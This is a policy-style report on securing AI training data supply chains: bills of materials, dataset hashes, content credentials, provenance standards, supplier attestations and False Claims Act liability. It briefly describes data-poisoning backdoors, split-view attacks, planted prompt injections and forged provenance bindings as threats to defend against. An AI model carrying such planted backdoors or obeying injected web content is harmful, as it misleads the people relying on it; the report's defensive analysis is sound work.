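In an ordinary software list, each entry stands for one component, such as a library that handles dates. A report of a flaw names the same component, so the buyer can match the two. With training data, the entry might read "web crawl" while the report names one website or one page on it. The August archive contains about 2.15 billion pages, and Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for their simplest backdoor.

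If a software library isn't on a complete bill of materials, the program doesn't contain it. That inference fails for individual websites when the bill lists only datasets. The volunteer-run advice site in the earlier example would not appear on the list even if its pages were in the training data, so the benefits agency could learn nothing from its absence.

A developer could also list the web domains in each dataset, with the number of pages from each. The agency could compare the list with block lists of malicious domains, or search it when someone exposes a fraudulent site. The list would not help much against malicious edits to Wikipedia or malicious comments on other people's sites. To catch those, the developer would need to record every page's address, crawl time and hash. For the August archive, the hashes alone would take up about 137 gigabytes as text.

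The full record is too large to attach to a tender, but a company that trains large models can store and search it. The agency doesn't need to hold the record if the developer keeps it and agrees to answer questions from it. The record would have to describe the data that remained after filtering, because a site can be in the original crawl and never reach the model. Publishing the record would also create a security risk, because a complete list of sources and crawl dates would show an attacker which sites are worth editing and when. CISA accepts access controls on bills of materials for software, as long as they don't stop authorised parties from sharing the data.

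### What an "unknown" entry is worth

A blank field in a bill of materials could mean that the supplier doesn't know the answer, won't give it or forgot to ask. In their 2026 update, CISA and its partners say the author should state whether missing information is unknown to it or withheld. The author should also have a process for handling questions about security information it has removed. If essential data is withheld, a buyer may treat the bill of materials as incomplete.

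The distinction between "withheld" and "unknown" is useful, but it depends on who wrote the document. Suppose the model developer in the benefits agency example refuses to name its web sources. If the developer writes the bill of materials, it should record the sources as "withheld". If the integrator writes it, it should record them as "unknown", because the developer never told it what they were. The agency could then read "unknown" as a sign that nobody has the information, when the developer does. The agency should check the author field before interpreting any "unknown", and find out whether the integrator asked the developer.

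An entry marked "unknown" lets the agency compare bidders, decide whether the gap is acceptable for this use, and look for other evidence, such as tests of the model. It is not evidence that the data is safe or unsafe. If a supplier has marked its gaps honestly, the agency can trust the completed entries somewhat more.

### What a single hash is worth

If a curator adds new pages to a dataset every month, last month's hash no longer matches, and the mismatch could mean tampering or a routine update. It is harder to tell which with the G7 list because it has no element for a dataset's version or date. Friedman and Leiserson include one in their proposed list and suggest a time-stamped release identifier for datasets that change often. They accept that hashing can be difficult for very large collections and would allow equivalent methods of identifying a version.

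When a developer filters a dataset before training, the hash of the final data will not match anything the original curator published, so a buyer who sees only that hash has nothing to compare it with. The developer needs to record the hash of the data it downloaded, the hash of the data it trained on, and the steps in between.

The hash may also cover less than the buyer thinks. The G7 guidance gives "the hash over the dataset file" as its example. For LAION-400M, that file is only the list of web addresses and captions, so the hash would still match after a split-view attack changed the images. The entry needs to state whether the hash covers the list or the downloaded images.

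Even buyers who can't recompute hashes can use them after an incident. If researchers identify a compromised release and publish its hash, anyone can search their bills of materials for that value. This works only if suppliers hashed the same files in the same way, so the record should also name the hashing method. The G7 list has an element for the method in its models cluster but not in its datasets cluster.

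### How complete real records are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest measurement so far. It covers 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The study used an OWASP tool to generate a bill of materials for each model from its public page. The tool scores each one out of 100 on how many of the expected fields it could fill. Up to 60 points are for the basic structure, metadata and identification of the model, 30 for documentation of the model and its data, and 10 for links to outside material. The tool deducts points if important fields are missing.

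The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. Every record had the required structural fields and 73% stated a licence, but only 39% had any information about datasets. The figure was about 38% for models that generate text. Among records for models linked to a research paper, 65% listed a dataset, compared with 35% of the rest.

Even these numbers may overstate how complete the records are, because a field can count as present when it contains almost nothing. Nearly every record had a description, but Erfan and colleagues checked for placeholder text and found only 211 meaningful ones, or 0.22%. The scores are also poor guides to data provenance. Most of the models named no dataset, yet the lowest score in the collection was 46.6, so a tender with a minimum score of 45 would exclude none of them.

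In other respects the study may be too harsh. Seven documentation fields, including the one for training information, were empty in all 97,940 records. It is hard to believe that no developer on Hugging Face wrote anything about training, so the tool probably missed some of what they wrote. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction methods may have affected the results. A developer that wrote its own bill of materials could make it more complete, and some research tools create a signed one during training. The study also provides little evidence about closed models, whose developers don't publish them on Hugging Face.

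Gaps in a bill of materials can last for years, even for ordinary software. US guidance has included the supplier's name among the minimum elements of an SBOM since 2021. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested three tools that generate SBOMs, in two software ecosystems, and none of them filled in that field. Part of the problem was that "supplier" could mean either the firm that wrote the software or the one that distributed it. CISA and its partners replaced the field with "component producer" in 2026 and expect some ambiguity to remain. A dataset's origin is much harder to define than the maker of a software library.

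### Why suppliers don't offer these records and buyers don't ask

Friedman and Leiserson say the main obstacle is the lack of agreement on what an AI bill of materials must contain. Formats exist and governments have endorsed transparency, but suppliers don't know which fields customers will want, customers don't know what they can reasonably request, and toolmakers don't know what to build. Friedman led US government work on SBOMs for years, so he is an advocate as well as an expert. His experience is still relevant, because SBOMs spread after industry and government had agreed on a short list of minimum elements.

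In their view, the G7 list does not fill this gap. A voluntary list can't set a minimum standard, and some of its elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for suppliers to answer consistently. They also criticise the working group for drawing up the list without broad participation from the people who would have to use it.

A better list wouldn't solve the problem of commercial secrecy. Many of the largest developers treat their training data and its lineage as trade secrets, so this information is often missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers mark them as known gaps, in the hope that visible gaps and customer pressure will gradually change the norm.

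Their starting list has fields for a dataset's name, version or date, location, hash or equivalent, sensitivity, licence, supplier and creator, plus links to supporting documents. They put the original sources, parent datasets, country of origin and processing history in a second group that needs more work before anyone can standardise it. This is a sensible order for getting suppliers started, but most of the information relevant to web poisoning is in the second group. An agency that received only the first group would know which datasets its supplier used and where the supplier got them, but little about who could have added or changed data in them.

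Friedman and Leiserson warn that simply demanding bills of materials by a fixed date would lead each agency to define the document differently, force suppliers to present similar data in several ways, and give industry a good reason to oppose the idea. Waiting for a voluntary agreement is also risky, because without customer demand the discussion may never finish. They recommend setting a deadline and working toward agreement at the same time. Their model legislation would give an official 540 days to settle the minimum elements with industry and researchers, and another 180 days to write the requirement into procurement rules.

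For now, a contract could require the supplier to keep an inventory of its software, models and datasets without handing it over. The inventory would have to be good enough for the supplier to assess quickly whether a newly discovered problem affects its product. This is less demanding for the supplier and protects its secrets, but the buyer has to trust the supplier's statement that the inventory exists and is adequate. Friedman and Leiserson suggest contract law, false-claims law and outside certification as safeguards.

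Proponents argue that these records are worth adopting despite the gaps, mainly because they improve incentives and speed up responses to problems. A supplier that has to list its datasets must first find out what they are, and may avoid the ones it can't explain. Buyers can compare products using information other than sales material. When a problem emerges, a supplier with a searchable inventory can respond sooner than one that has to reconstruct its training data from old files. Proponents also argue that enforcement is easy, because anyone can check whether a bill of materials exists and is well formed, and a mismatch between the bill and the product may by itself be a breach of contract.

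The last argument is weaker for training data than for software. An analyst can examine a program and find a library that the supplier failed to list, but nobody can recover a list of datasets from a model's parameters. The argument about speed applies better to training data. If someone exposes the benefits advice site as a fraud, the agency will want to know within days whether the assistant's base model was trained on it. The integrator can answer only if the developer kept records of individual sites and agreed in its own contract to search them on request.

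## What content provenance standards prove about a file or dataset

A supplier compiles a bill of materials at the end of the supply chain, from whatever records have reached it. Provenance standards are meant to start the record earlier, when someone creates a file or offers a dataset to others. Content credentials do this for single files by attaching signed metadata to a photo, video or document. Joint government guidance recommended them in May 2025. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, has separate standards for describing whole datasets.

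### How a content credential works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes the specification for content credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials* uses the example of a photo from a camera that supports the standard:

1. The camera writes several assertions, which are statements about the photo. They include information about the camera and a thumbnail of the image.
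2. It computes one or more hashes of the photo and adds them as another assertion. C2PA calls this a hard binding, because the hashes match only this file.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key.
5. It packages the assertions, claim and signature as a manifest and embeds the manifest in the photo file. "Content credential" is the non-technical name for the manifest.

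If the photographer later crops the photo in a program that supports the standard, the program keeps the first manifest and adds a second one that records the crop. A program without this support may leave no record of the edit. If a supporting program then signs the photo, the new signature covers the cropped version, but the recorded history omits the crop.

A validator, a program that checks credentials, first checks the signature with the signer's public key. It then traces the signer's certificate back to a list of trusted issuers. The certificate is a file that ties the key to a named holder. The validator also recomputes the hashes of the assertions and the photo. If everything matches, the viewer has good evidence that a trusted product signed these statements about this photo and that nobody has changed the statements or the photo since.

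Like any valid digital signature, a valid credential doesn't show that the signed statements are true, and C2PA says its credentials are not a judgement about truth. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) likewise advises that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. A credential can therefore support a claim about who signed a file or whether it has changed since signing, but not a claim that its content is true.

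### Text and stripped credentials

Content credentials began with media files, but they can also cover text, according to guidance from the U.S. Department of Defense. Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification has three methods for embedding a manifest in text, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. A publisher can encode the manifest as invisible characters in plain text, place it in a comment block in a structured file, or put it in an HTML tag on a web page. The invisible characters survive copying and pasting. A publisher can also store the manifest separately in an online repository.

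A training pipeline could easily destroy any of the embedded forms. Developers usually extract the main text from a web page and discard the HTML tags, and many also clean up unusual characters. Even if the manifest survived, its hash would no longer match the shortened text. To use the credentials, a developer would have to check them on the page the crawler saved and keep the result with the extracted text.

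*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes remove an image's credentials. The stripped image looks the same as one that never had a credential, so a missing credential is not evidence of tampering.

C2PA's remedy for a lost manifest is a soft binding, which is an invisible watermark in the image or a fingerprint computed from its appearance. A validator can use either to look up the manifest in a repository. But a fingerprint also has to match near-copies, so it is less exact than a hash. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes attacks in which content is made to match someone else's soft binding and inherit a legitimate history. An attacker can also strip a manifest and attach a new one with different assertions.

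### Who may sign

C2PA keeps a trust list of certificate authorities. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that these authorities issue signing certificates to products that conform to C2PA's rules, and that conforming validators must consult the list. The signer is therefore usually the maker of a camera, an editing program or an AI image generator, and the credential may not identify the person who used the product. An optional extension lets people and organisations add their own identity.

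*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that C2PA certifies products largely on the basis of companies' own reports, without examining how the products work. It also found that validators can miss forgeries. In one demonstration, a Nikon Z6 III camera signed an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which meant that validators should no longer trust it. More than six months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid and another validator reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. The C2PA specification makes the revocation check optional to protect users' privacy.

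The team also replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and no validator detected the change. This matters for training data because investigators use dates to work out whether a planted page could be in a dataset. Credentials can also expire. An image from an Arizona state pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of the team's suggestions, but by the team's account version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

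Golaszewski and colleagues noted that content credentials were not yet an international standard. A draft, ISO/DIS 22144, is in ISO's fast-track process. According to ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, a positive vote would send it to publication. An agency that wants to cite the standard in a tender should first check whether ISO has published it.

### Records for whole datasets

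The Data & Trust Alliance's standards came from companies that wanted to know more about the data they buy and reuse. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, the members include IBM, Pfizer and Nielsen. They collected problems from 25 use cases and reduced 53 candidate standards to eight. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the areas they cover:

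- source: where the data originated
- lineage: what has happened to the data over time
- legal rights: who may use the data and under what circumstances
- privacy and protection: the level of security it needs
- recency: when someone generated the data
- data type: what kind of data it is and how someone generated it
- intended use: what the data is for
- restrictions: what users must not do with it

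A record also includes the dataset's title, a unique identifier, the location of the metadata and the version of the standard. Version 1.0.0 has 22 fields, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a third-party guide to the standards. Eight describe the data's source, six describe how it was created, and eight describe how others may use it.

Unlike the dataset elements in the G7 list, these standards have a separate place for dates. They also suit purchased data well. If the integrator in the benefits agency example buys several thousand synthetic case summaries, the record should show who produced them, when and by what method. If the record also names the exact model that wrote them, the integrator can check whether that model shares a base with the one being fine-tuned. Most of the hidden transfer that Cloud and colleagues found required a shared base.

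The standards are much less informative about a web crawl, whose content comes from millions of strangers. Four of their eight areas concern permissions, privacy and proper use, and none covers searching for malicious content.

Large companies seem to be the main users so far. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) is a case study of how IBM used the standards when clearing new datasets for its teams. More than 50 organisations tested the standards before version 1.0.0 was released, according to CMS Critic. In March 2025, OASIS Open's *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance's Data Provenance Standards* (2025) announced a committee to develop them into formal technical standards, with support from Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and others. These sources show interest in the standards, but not how many training datasets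 come with a completed record.

### How accurate existing dataset labels are

A standard can require a field without ensuring that people fill it in correctly. The best evidence on this comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine learning researchers who audited public datasets by hand. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the first audit, which covered 44 popular collections containing 1,858 fine-tuning datasets. The researchers gathered every licence reported on three websites, in research papers and in the collections themselves, then looked for one that the creators had given to the data itself. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

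They compared their results with the labels on each website:

| Website | No licence shown | Same category as the auditors' | Too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The auditors could not find a licence for 30% of the datasets, so the websites were missing many licences that existed. The last column includes cases where the website showed no licence but the auditors found a non-commercial or academic restriction. Most of the disagreement comes from missing labels, but the existing labels were also unreliable. Of the 569 datasets with a licence on Hugging Face, the auditors put 309 (54%) in a different category. A common mistake was to apply the licence for a project's code to its data.

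Source labels are harder to score because there is often nothing to compare them with. Volunteers read about 500 academic papers to find out where the text came from. Even so, 7% of the datasets drew on web pages that the dataset creators had not identified. Mahari and colleagues report that the original sources often can no longer be identified after the data has been repackaged several times.

This repackaging can hide restrictions on a dataset's sources. The second audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), expanded the sample to 3,916 datasets and traced each one to its original sources, sometimes through a chain of websites and papers. Only 25% of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% of text tokens came from datasets with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source, often because a commercial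 model had generated some of the material. Across text, speech and video, the dataset's licence was inconsistent with its sources' terms for more than 55% of the content.

The same audit found that the most common generator of synthetic text was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15% of synthetic datasets. A buyer worried about traits passing from one model to another could not tell from that label which model to test.

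A wrong licence is not a sign of poisoning. The second audit builds on the first, so the two are not independent, and they looked mostly at fine-tuning data from 2024 or earlier, whose labels may have improved since. Still, a licence is one of the easier facts to record about a dataset, and people often got it wrong or left it out. A supplier that filled in its bill of materials from these websites would have copied the errors, and a completeness score like the one Erfan and colleagues used would have counted each wrong licence as a completed field.

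### How little of the web carries credentials

Signed records could prevent some of these errors, because a signature would show whether anyone had changed a label since its author wrote it. C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of content credentials, but very little published material is signed.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for news, checks news sites for credentials every month. In November 2026, its *Metawatch* (2026) found them on about 40 of 7,350 images (0.54%) from 477 sites. The share was 0.22% in July, but so few images had credentials that a handful of publishers could account for the rise.

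The July results in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) list 15 images with credentials, 13 of which were valid. One of the other two images had been changed after signing, and the other's certificate had expired. OpenAI had signed six, more than any other organisation, and four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website.

These figures cover only the main image of each recent article. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) notes that such images are more likely than others to come from an agency with their credit intact, so the share for all web images may be lower. It also explains that a crawler can't easily tell whether a publisher never added metadata or a delivery network removed it. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for text, which matters more for language models.

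No developer appears to have announced that it uses content credentials to select training data. So far, the credentials are relevant to training mainly as a way to opt out. A publisher can attach a training and data mining assertion to a file, stating whether others may use it to train AI. According to IPTC, the European Commission is considering this assertion as one of several recognised opt-out signals, and a final list is expected in late 2026. A developer could use the assertion to check whether it has permission to use a file, but not whether the file is safe.

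### Whether signed sources would keep out poisoned data

Training only on signed material would make it harder to attack a dataset by buying an expired domain and replacing its images. The buyer wouldn't get the previous owner's secret key, so a developer that had recorded the expected signer would notice the replacement. A plain hash would also catch it, but would reject images that the website had only resized. The website could sign those images again, so signatures might keep some of the data that hash checks discard.

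Signatures would help less with the other attacks. A fraudster who runs an advice site could sign every page, including the one with the false appeal deadline. An honest site's signature could also cover an attacker's words. If Wikipedia signed its articles automatically, it would sign a malicious edit made just before a snapshot. A news site that signed whole pages would also sign the comments below each story.

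More secure cameras don't solve this problem. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes an iPhone 18 Pro mode that signs image data as the sensor captures it. Developers soon objected that someone could photograph a fake image on a screen and get a genuine signature.

Admitting only signed material would also exclude most of the web. If text carried credentials at the same rate as IPTC's news images, Beam's 9.7 trillion tokens of filtered web text would shrink to about 52 billion, a fifth of what Souly and colleagues used to train their 13-billion-parameter model. The remaining data could be unrepresentative. OpenAI was the most common signer in the July sample, so a filter for signed images might favour AI-generated ones.

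Signing can at least make attackers easier to trace. Without signatures, an attacker can spread pages across hundreds of apparently unrelated sites, and investigators have to find each one. If all the pages were signed with the same key, a developer could search for that key, delete everything signed with it and refuse any new material that carried it. The attacker would then need a new signing identity to continue. This works only if the developer has kept the signer's details throughout processing, and it helps only with models trained afterwards.

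The argument is weaker when the credential identifies only a product. Thousands of honest people may use the same camera or editing program as the attacker, and removing everything that product signed would discard their work too. Requiring credentials to identify a person would narrow the search but also exclude people with good reasons to publish anonymously.

Accountability is easier to achieve with small datasets from known suppliers. The integrator could require the seller of its synthetic case summaries to sign each delivery. If the seller later discovered that someone had tampered with its model, the integrator could find the affected files, remove them and fine-tune a clean copy of the base model, at far lower cost than repeating pre-training. The signed record of who supplied the data could also help the integrator recover that cost.

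## What a supplier attestation promises and what follows if it is false

An attestation goes further than a signature on a dataset record because the supplier makes a formal promise, and the buyer may be able to recover money if that promise is false. The attestation's value depends heavily on its wording.

The main government text recommending attestations for training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations that use third-party datasets or models to "strongly consider requiring" a formal certification that these are free from "known compromised data". The guidance doesn't oblige agencies to require this certification or suppliers to provide it.

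### The parts of an attestation

Suppose the benefits agency asks its integrator for a one-sentence certificate in those words. The sentence would leave most of the important terms open:

- Signatory: the integrator could sign while knowing almost nothing about the base model's training data. The model developer's signature would be worth more, but the agency has no contract with the developer.
- Claim: "compromised" could mean only data that someone altered after collection, or it could include pages that an attacker wrote from the start. The page with the false appeal deadline never changed after the crawler copied it, so a developer could argue that it was not compromised.
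- Data: the certificate might cover the pre-training data, the integrator's fine-tuning examples, or both.
- Period: a statement signed in June does not cover what the developer learns in July, or the next version of the model.
- Evidence: the signer might attach a list of the sources it checked and the results, or nothing at all.
- Remedy: if the statement is false, the agency might be entitled to prompt notice, a replacement model or a refund, but only if the contract provides for it.

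### What "known" leaves out

The word "known" is a knowledge qualifier, which limits a promise to what the signer knows. When the developer in the example starts training in June, only the attacker knows that the advice page is malicious, so the developer could honestly sign the certificate that day. If someone exposed the site as a fraud a year later, the agency would have a poisoned model, but the developer would not have broken its promise.

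The qualifier therefore excludes any attack that nobody has discovered yet. The certificate would still cover dataset releases that researchers have reported as compromised and websites that the developer's own staff have flagged. Ruling these out is useful because a developer might not notice that a curator has withdrawn a dataset.

Because the certificate covers only "known" planted pages, it also gives the developer no reason to look for them. A developer that searches its data and finds planted pages must remove or disclose them before it can sign, while one that never searches can sign immediately. The more careless of two bidders may therefore find the certificate easier to provide.

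A contract can reduce this problem by defining knowledge to include whatever a stated search would have found. For example, it might require the developer, in the month before signing, to compare the web addresses in its training data with named block lists and published incident reports. The contract should also say whose knowledge counts. Otherwise, a security researcher at the developer could know about a bad site while the executive who signs does not.

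NSA and its partners ask for no more than this because they consider filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and think it impractical, for now, to prescribe precise methods. They ask more of curators, who should be able to certify that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it, though only "to the best of their ability". Even that is hard to certify for a web crawl, which the agencies say has no trusted curator to detect malicious edits. They recommend that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid it until better safeguards exist.

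### Three possible wordings

In the same guidance, the agencies say that curators and model providers should ideally attest to their filtering methods and give evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. A promise of this kind covers the developer's process rather than the data itself. The table compares illustrative drafts of both kinds, along with one about the developer's knowledge.

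| Type | Draft wording | Could a developer truthfully sign it? | What would show it was false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The training data contains no malicious content. | Not with any confidence if the data came from the open web | A single planted page |
| Knowledge-based | On the date of signing, the developer knows of no compromised data in the training data. | Usually, even if it has never looked | Proof that the developer knew, such as an internal email |
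| Process-based | The developer ran the filters in Annex A on every document before training. Annex B reports how many planted test documents they removed. | Yes, if it did the work and kept records | Logs showing that it skipped some of the data, or misreported test results |

A careful developer would refuse to sign the absolute wording, even though it looks best for the buyer. Common Crawl found prompt injections in its July 2026 archive, so a developer that had trained on the whole archive would be making a false statement by signing it. A tender that required this wording would favour bidders that didn't understand the promise or were willing to risk making a false one.

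An absolute promise is more reasonable for a small dataset, but still risky. The integrator's staff could read several thousand synthetic case summaries, but reading would not reveal hidden traits like those Cloud and colleagues studied. The integrator could therefore safely promise only that its staff had read every summary and found nothing harmful.

The agency can check the process-based wording against records, but a developer can accurately describe a useless process. The quality filters in Graf and colleagues' tests did not single out planted comments, so a developer that relied on similar filters could sign a true statement and still have little protection. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports that US government practitioners made a similar point about software at a July 2025 meeting, comparing the problem to a clean kitchen that still produces dangerous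 food.

The test results in Annex B are therefore the most informative part of the promise. They should cover the kind of attack the buyer is worried about. A filter that catches gibberish may miss a well-written page with a false appeal deadline, and the benefits agency is more concerned about the false deadline.

An agency could combine a process-based statement with a knowledge-based one that defines the search, and add a duty to report later discoveries. This duty would fill the largest gap left by the word "known", because it would cover pages exposed as malicious after the developer signs.

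### How the US required software attestations, then stopped

The US government has tried attestation on a large scale for ordinary software. The policy grew out of a May 2021 executive order that followed the SolarWinds breach, in which alleged Russian hackers got into federal agencies, according to CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds 'burdensome' Biden-era secure software memo*. OMB's September 2022 memorandum M-22-18, Young's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), allowed agencies to use new third-party software only if its producer attested to following secure development practices set by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Producers attested to how they built the software, not that it was free of flaws.

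A producer that couldn't attest to one of the practices could instead name the practice, document how it was reducing the risk in the meantime, and submit a plan for adopting it. The agency could use the software if it found the documents satisfactory. A similar option would suit training data, since a developer may have good records for recent crawls and poor ones for datasets it bought years ago.

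A second memorandum, M-23-16, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18, Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2023), told agencies to collect attestations from the producer of the finished product, not from the makers of its components. Young reasoned that the producer is best placed to ensure the product's security. Agencies did not need attestations for software that anyone can obtain free of charge, because users cannot negotiate with its makers.

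Both rules would leave large gaps if a government copied them for training data. The benefits agency would get a signature from the integrator but none from the developer. An agency that downloaded a free open-weight model directly would get no signature.

CISA's common form for these attestations won White House approval in March 2024, and later that month CISA opened an online repository for completed forms, as MeriTalk reported. Crowell & Moring's *CISA Releases Draft Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* lists what signers would attest to under the 2023 draft:

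- They developed and built the software in secure environments.
- They made a good-faith effort to maintain trusted source code supply chains.
- They maintained provenance data for their own and third-party code.
- They used automated tools or comparable processes to check for vulnerabilities.

The provenance item covered code, so the maker of an AI product could have signed truthfully without keeping any record of its training data. The phrase "good-faith effort" also weakens the promise, much as a knowledge qualifier does.

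In January 2025, just before leaving office, President Biden ordered a stricter attestation system. His order (Federal Register, 2025) stated that some suppliers committed to security practices but left well-known, exploitable flaws unfixed. Suppliers would have had to submit machine-readable attestations with supporting evidence. CISA would have checked a sample, and the National Cyber Director would have published the results and been encouraged to refer failures to the Attorney General.

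President Trump cancelled this plan in June 2025 but left the existing form in place, according to Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) called the software accounting processes "unproven and burdensome".

OMB used the same phrase when it dropped the original requirement on 23 January 2026. Its director, Vought (2026), rescinded both earlier memoranda in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05). The new memorandum criticizes the old policy for putting compliance ahead of real investment in security, keeping agencies from tailoring their requirements, and failing to account for insecure hardware.

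The attestation form is now optional, but agencies must still keep a full inventory of their software and hardware and set assurance policies that match their risks. Their contracts may also require a software bill of materials on request. For a cloud platform, Vought advises agencies to specify that the bill of materials must describe the live production system. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, notes that M-26-05 does not define "software", so it may not cover everything that the older memoranda did.

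### Whether the form improved security

The decision divided the software security community. The critics quoted by Cybersecurity Dive included Friedman and Leiserson, who wrote the policy memo on AI bills of materials. Friedman argued that the form helped agencies that lacked the resources to design their own approach to risk, and spared suppliers dozens of different requirements. Leiserson called removing it without a replacement "an unequivocal step backward". Both had worked on cybersecurity policy in the Biden administration, so they were defending a policy close to their own work.

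Henry Young of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the form was hard to apply consistently and took resources away from managing real risks. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable said some agencies kept asking extra questions after the common form came out. Companies also told him that agencies had wanted attestations for products long out of support.

The paperwork itself may not have been the main problem. The government estimated that the form would take three hours and 20 minutes. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner wrote that SAFECode, the software security body he directs, had not found it especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would already meet the requirements. Old products were harder to document. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) reports that one practitioner at a March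 2025 meeting described the documentation for a 30-year-old build system as a nightmare.

James Lewis, a former government official, told Cybersecurity Dive that the real burden was suppliers' fear of liability if they misrepresented their security. If he is right, that fear is partly an argument for the form, because it gives suppliers a reason to check the facts before they sign.

Nobody appears to have measured whether suppliers that signed the form then produced safer software. The requirement ended less than two years after the form appeared, which left little time to find out. Most of the evidence comes from small private meetings where practitioners spoke anonymously.

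At one such meeting in August 2024, a government participant said the concept was sound but the execution was not, according to *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025). Some agencies collected the forms but did not upload them to the central repository because of the extra work. Participants also wondered which agency had the resources to enforce the policy.

The 18 industry practitioners at the March 2025 meeting disagreed about the attestation's value. Some thought that making the chief executive responsible had changed company culture in a way that a checklist never would. Others pointed out that chief executives attested only to the best of their knowledge, which left room for interpretation. Lin and colleagues also report a well-known trick in which some companies avoided changing the version number of older software, which needed no attestation until it had a major version change. A training data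 clause tied to a model's name would be open to the same trick, because a developer could retrain the model and keep the name.

These comments show how companies responded to the rule, but not whether it prevented any attacks. It is also unclear what removing the rule will do. Schwartz thought in early 2026 that it was too soon to say, and that much would depend on the largest agencies. Even the Information Technology Industry Council, which welcomed the change, urged the White House to prevent inconsistent requirements across agencies.

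### Liability under the False Claims Act

A false attestation to a US federal agency can lead to a case under the False Claims Act. The Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, causes someone else to submit one, or makes a false statement material to such a claim. A liable company can owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the proceeds.

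The Act defines "knowingly" more broadly than everyday speech does, to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth and reckless disregard for it. The government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. In 2023 the Supreme Court held, in a case about pharmacy prices, that the test is what the defendant thought and believed, so an honest mistake is not enough for liability. The statement must also be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision to pay, so an agency should make clear in its tender that it will rely on the attestation.

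These rules affect the three draft wordings differently. A single planted page would make the absolute statement false, but a developer would not be liable under the Act if it sincerely believed the statement. It might still be in breach of contract, which doesn't usually depend on what the signer knew. A developer that signed knowing that nobody had examined the data would be in a weaker position, because that could amount to reckless disregard.

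The government has to show both that the statement was false and that the developer acted knowingly. Deliberate ignorance can satisfy the second requirement, but it may not satisfy the first if the statement covers only what the developer knew. If a developer avoided looking for compromised data, its statement that it knew of none might be literally true. A court might not accept that defence, but an agency can avoid the argument by defining the search that the developer must carry out.

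The process-based wording is the easiest to enforce. If a developer attests that it filtered every document when its engineers know it skipped a third of them, the company has knowingly made a false statement.

Two recent cybersecurity cases follow this pattern, although neither concerned AI training data. In both, contractors allegedly failed to meet security requirements. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* announced a settlement in June 2026 with LOGZONE, which provides logistics services to the Navy. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*, reported that the aerospace firm ILC Dover agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million without admitting liability.

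According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Justice Department maintains that a contractor can be liable even if no cyberattack took place. By the same reasoning, the government would only have to show that a supplier lied about its filtering or records. It would not have to prove that a model was poisoned, which would be very difficult. But the department rarely takes these cases to trial, so courts have had few chances to test this view.

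Hogan Lovells counted seven cybersecurity settlements in 2025 and found that most of the Justice Department's settlements begin with whistleblowers. Whistleblowers would probably be just as important for training data, since a developer's engineers can see whether it ran its filters and outsiders can't. Across all subjects, whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits under the Act in fiscal year 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026).

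A settlement does not repair the model and may come years after the false statement, so the benefits agency would also need remedies in its own contract, such as prompt notice, a search of the developer's records, and the right to stop paying or to receive a replacement model at the supplier's expense. The integrator could more easily promise to replace the model than to repair it, because retraining a base model could cost far more than the whole contract.

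### Self-attestation and outside assessment

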